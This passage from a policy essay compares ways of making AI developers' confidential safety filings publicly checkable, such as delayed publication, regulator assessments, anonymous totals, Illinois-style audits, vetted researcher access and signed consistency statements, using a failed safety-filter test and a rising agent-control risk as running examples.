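| Design | Parameter count | Failed filter test | "Moderate and rising" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication after a delay | Everyone, after a year or two | Everyone, after the fix in March | Everyone, perhaps in July |
| Regulator's published assessment | Nobody | Everyone, within months: that the filter failed and whether the fix is adequate | Everyone, within months: whether the regulator agrees |
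| Anonymous totals | Nobody | Everyone, the next year: how many companies had such a failure | Everyone, the next year: how many companies reported a rising risk |
| Independent audit | The auditor, within a year | The auditor, within a year; everyone a month later, if the company broke its own rules | The same as for the failed test |
| Access for vetted researchers | Researchers, if their project needs it | Researchers, once approved; everyone, when they publish | The same as for the failed test |
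| Signed consistency statement | Nobody | Everyone, at release: that the card hides no important failure | Everyone, at release: that the card's rating matches the internal one |

### Publication after a delay

A company could file a document with the regulator at once and publish it later, on a fixed date or after a set event such as the repair of a flaw. The European Medicines Agency likewise publishes clinical reports after it decides on a drug. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay before publishing how a company's internal AI models relate to its public ones.

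Delaying publication works well for secrets that lose their value. Rivals gain little from the parameter count of a two-year-old model, and the company can describe the failed test once the filter works. But the warning about the rising risk may come too late to help customers, because the company may have replaced the model by July. The delay also does little to make employees more candid, because someone who hesitates to write "rising" in a public card knows that a plaintiff's lawyer will be able to read it six months later.

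Some delays may be unnecessary. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic disclosed detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing the model.

The design fails if the company or the regulator can keep postponing the release date, so the law should set it. Neither the EU nor California has done so. The Code of Practice, which Zacherl reproduces, calls for summaries of companies' Model Reports "as necessary" and gives no date for releasing the reports themselves.

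### A regulator's published assessment

A regulator could keep a company's filing secret and publish its own assessment of it, as the FDA does with its reviews of approved drugs. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to do this, and the AI Office appears to have published no such assessment by early December 2026. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show what such an assessment could look like.

This approach suits both the failed test and the rising risk. Officials could report that the filter failed and that they have seen the repair and consider it adequate, without explaining how the attackers got past the filter. They could also say whether they agree with the company's view of the rising risk, which a system card can't do.

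The public assessment only partly protects companies' candor. A company that expects a harsh assessment has some of the same reasons to soften its filing as one that expects the filing itself to become public. Officials may also be cautious. American bank regulators wrote more boilerplate into their enforcement orders once they had to publish them, and an AI regulator might not want to announce that it was wrong to leave a model on the market.

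A verdict without supporting results would also be hard to check. Outsiders could use the FDA's reviews to correct the medical journals because the reviews contained results for individual trials. If an AI regulator wrote only that a company's safeguards were "adequate", readers would have to trust the regulator instead of the company. The assessment should therefore include failure rates, which are usually much safer to publish than the attacks used to measure them.

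### Anonymous totals

California will compile anonymized totals of critical safety incidents from 2027. Illinois will do something similar under SB 315, a 2026 law that closely follows California's. The first Illinois report is due by January 1, 2029, according to the bill's engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill in June 2026 under which a national center would publish periodic summaries of audit findings across companies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

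Companies have little to fear from a published total, so this design protects candor better than most. But it works poorly when there are very few companies. If six developers file reports and the state announces that one of them had a serious incident, a journalist can narrow it down to six companies, and each company that wasn't involved can narrow it down to five. Statistical agencies often withhold a figure when only a few firms contributed to it, but an AI regulator that did the same might have nothing to publish.

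Totals across developers could be most useful for tracking the rising risk of losing control of AI agents. If five of six developers judged that their agents were becoming harder to control, officials could warn legislators without naming any developer. But California does not require its annual reports to cover internal-use summaries, the documents most likely to contain such judgments. Illinois' engrossed text lets officials add any information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. They would still have to make the judgments comparable, since one company might rate a risk "moderate" that another would rate "low".

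A customer choosing between two models learns nothing from a total.

### Auditors who see everything

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Advocates had sought the same duty in California and New York, but it did not survive in either law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The process in Illinois has four steps:

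1. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.
2. The company gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its public documents, as Wilson Sonsini explains. It may impose security rules, which in the engrossed text include reading on its premises and limits on taking notes.
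3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any important deviations and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audit in the engrossed text covers the company's framework, its transparency reports, its confidential summaries of internal use, its redactions and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor would therefore have good reason to check whether each redaction was necessary and whether the summary sent to the state matched the assessment behind it. California's SB 53 does not assign anyone to make these checks.

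However, the auditor judges compliance rather than safety, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. The failed filter test and the rising risk would matter only if the company had handled either one in a way that broke its framework or another rule.

The company also redacts the audit report before the state receives it, so the auditor may know more than the regulator. The EU's Digital Services Act handles this better. It lets large online platforms remove confidential passages from their published audit reports, but requires them to send regulators the complete reports and explain the removals.

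Anthropic proposed a stronger version in June 2026, which the California committee quotes. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the company's most capable models and ask questions. It would then publish a review of the company's reasoning and redactions, and state whether it disagreed about the level of risk. It could not reveal trade secrets such as a model's parameter count, but it could publish its view that a risk was rising, even if the company had followed every rule.

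### California's auditor laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit. One of them, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, anyone who offers or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor's report must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. That would tell a reader how far to trust the conclusion, but the auditor only has to give the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

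SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents it as carrying out a main recommendation of the Governor's expert panel, which is partly fair. In the panel's report, Bommasani and colleagues favor independent checks on companies' safety claims under the motto "trust but verify". But they list third-party evaluation alongside public information and whistleblower protection, and they do not endorse any particular bill. Their report therefore supports audits that accompany public evidence but gives little support to private audits that replace it.

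The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, backed both bills as a framework for safety and accountability. In comments quoted by the committee, it argued that the state should set the goals and accredited experts should check whether AI systems meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations were more skeptical. They wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked common procedures, rules of conduct and resources. They wanted auditors to have a duty of confidentiality and face legal consequences for misconduct. The lack of an established profession is a reasonable objection to requiring audits immediately, but a weaker one to requiring them from 2028, because few people will train as auditors before anyone has to hire them.

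### Does an audit only move the question of trust?

Someone who doesn't trust a developer may see no reason to trust an auditor the developer chose and paid. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer hires its auditor each year, and the engrossed text doesn't stop it from replacing a strict one.

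An auditor is easier to check than a developer. The auditor does not sell the model, and it signs its report, explains its method and can lose other clients if its work proves careless. In California, auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, and the state can remove them from the register. A false statement gets through only if both the company and the auditor fail. METR, for example, caught a false statement in Anthropic's risk report.

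This reply depends heavily on the auditor's independence. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 safety claims are false. An independent auditor might catch seven of them, while one anxious to keep the client might catch only one. Readers would also be worse off in the second case because the audit would have persuaded some of them to stop checking.

Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer, but Illinois lets the company pay. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only during the audit.

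The objection is therefore strongest against an audit that publishes only a conclusion. If the report also includes the method, the gaps in the auditor's access and the main failure rates, outsiders can judge part of the audit for themselves.

### Access for vetted researchers

Unlike auditors, who answer questions set by a law or a contract, researchers choose their own. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it asks the platform for the data. The platform then has 15 days to object that access would endanger its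 security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the regulator decides which researchers get access to a company's data. The AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, and METR's researchers had access at Anthropic only because the company chose to give it. The safe harbor that Bommasani and colleagues recommend would protect outsiders who test a model, but it would not give them access to the company's files.

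If AI developers had a similar duty, a specialist in biological risks could read the transcripts of the 20 attempts on the filter and judge whether 6 was the right count. The company would have some protection, because the specialist could not publish its secrets. But it would know that a critical stranger might read its internal judgments, so this design probably reduces candor more than an anonymous total does.

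The vetting system's main weakness is speed. It opened in October 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms came under the Digital Services Act. Companies may also resist. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. An AI developer would probably fight harder to protect internal files.

Vetted access is therefore better for questions that are still useful after a model is no longer in use, such as how often risks that companies called "rising" later caused harm.

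### A signed consistency statement

In the simplest design, a senior executive would sign a declaration that they had read both the confidential filing and the public card, and that nothing in the filing would give a reasonable reader of the card a materially different view of the model's risks. The declaration reveals no secrets, and the regulator can check it against the filing it already has.

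Since 2002, US financial law has similarly required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify that, to their knowledge, its regular reports contain no materially false statements or misleading omissions. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. SB 53 and the Code of Practice do not require a consistency statement.

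The parameter count causes no difficulty, because leaving it out of the card does not mislead anyone about the risk. The statement would be valuable for the rising risk, because an executive could not honestly sign it if the card rated the risk "low" without explaining the difference. The failed test is harder, because a card that says the filter "blocked most attempts" is literally true (it blocked 14 of 20), but many readers would imagine a much better result. The executive would have to decide whether the difference was material, and would have an obvious interest in deciding it wasn't.

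A company could also make both documents vague, so the statement needs a filing with required contents, such as the Model Report, and someone who can compare both documents with the underlying records. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could make that comparison as part of their existing work, because they will see the unredacted text and, under the engrossed version, must check compliance with the ban on misleading statements.
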